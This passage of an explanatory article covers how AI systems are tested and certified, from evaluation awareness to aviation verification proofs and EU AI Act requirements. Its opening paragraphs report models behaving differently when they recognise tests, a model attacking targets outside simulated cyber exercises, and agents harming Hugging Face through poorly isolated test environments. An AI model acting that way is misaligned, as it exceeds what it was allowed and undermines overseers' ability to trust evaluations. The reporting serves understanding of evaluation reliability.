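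A more direct check is to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, cites an experiment in which Anthropic inhibited the internal representations linked to this awareness. This made the model modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse, with limited effects on other tests. For the later Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic again reports that awareness seemed to have only modest effects on behaviour. This evidence suggests that, at least for these models, recognising a test makes some results a little too favourable.

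A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also look worse in tests, because it may be careless if it thinks nothing is real. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, where it attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. The institute couldn't tell how much this contributed to the attacks, but a rule that more explicitly forbade internet access reduced them to 2 in 500.

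Test environments can be less isolated than testers assume, as several incidents in 2026 showed, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face. A test in a poorly isolated environment can cause real damage, and its score is less reliable if the model can fetch answers from outside. OpenAI has since introduced stricter isolation and monitors all of Astra's tool use, including during tests.

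### Certificates in aviation

Aviation engineers have taken a particular interest in proofs because they can't wait for failures in use to find out whether a system is safe. The best-known example is the collision-avoidance networks mentioned earlier, which come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft when and how to turn. Its rules originally filled a very large table, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in far less memory.

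Verifiers then checked whether the networks follow basic rules. For example, if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". A proof covers every combination of distance, angle and speed in the stated range.

But each rule concerns a single piece of advice, and whether two aircraft collide depends on the whole sequence of advice and on how the aircraft move. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the advice and the motion together in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight, and still found cases where the aircraft collided. The proofs about single decisions were correct, but they could not establish that the system prevents collisions.

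The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied a less dramatic use in *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023). Their example was a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing from sensor readings, so that an airline can plan maintenance. It has to meet requirements of several kinds:

- Small errors in the readings must change the estimate only slightly.
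- If a reading that indicates wear rises, the estimated life must not rise.
- Readings in a given range must lead to an estimate in a given range.

The second requirement shows how formal methods can add engineering knowledge about bearings to a robustness certificate. But like the constant classifier mentioned earlier, a network that always answers "500 hours" would pass the first two requirements, so engineers still need test data on accuracy. They also need evidence that the sensors work and that the requirements are correct. In the study, proofs support particular steps in showing that a trained network is stable and robust. Those steps are part of a much larger process that covers the data, the training and the finished aircraft system.

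### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. They must also take suitable measures against attacks, and the article names adversarial examples and manipulated training data. It doesn't specify a perturbation set, an attack, a metric or a minimum score.

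Article 9 comes closer to a numerical requirement. Providers must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. They choose the thresholds themselves, but cannot do so after seeing the results.

These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

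The ISO/IEC 24029 standards describe ways to measure the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, including how to state a property and the range of inputs it covers. Neither part sets a minimum radius or certified accuracy that a network must reach.

A single numerical limit in law would not suit every system, since one that suits a bearing monitor would make no sense for a chatbot. But the lack of a figure leaves providers a lot of freedom. A company could report accuracy under a weak attack and call the result appropriate, and an auditor would have no official figure to compare it with. Harmonised European standards are supposed to supply more detail. Under the Act, a provider who follows them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover.
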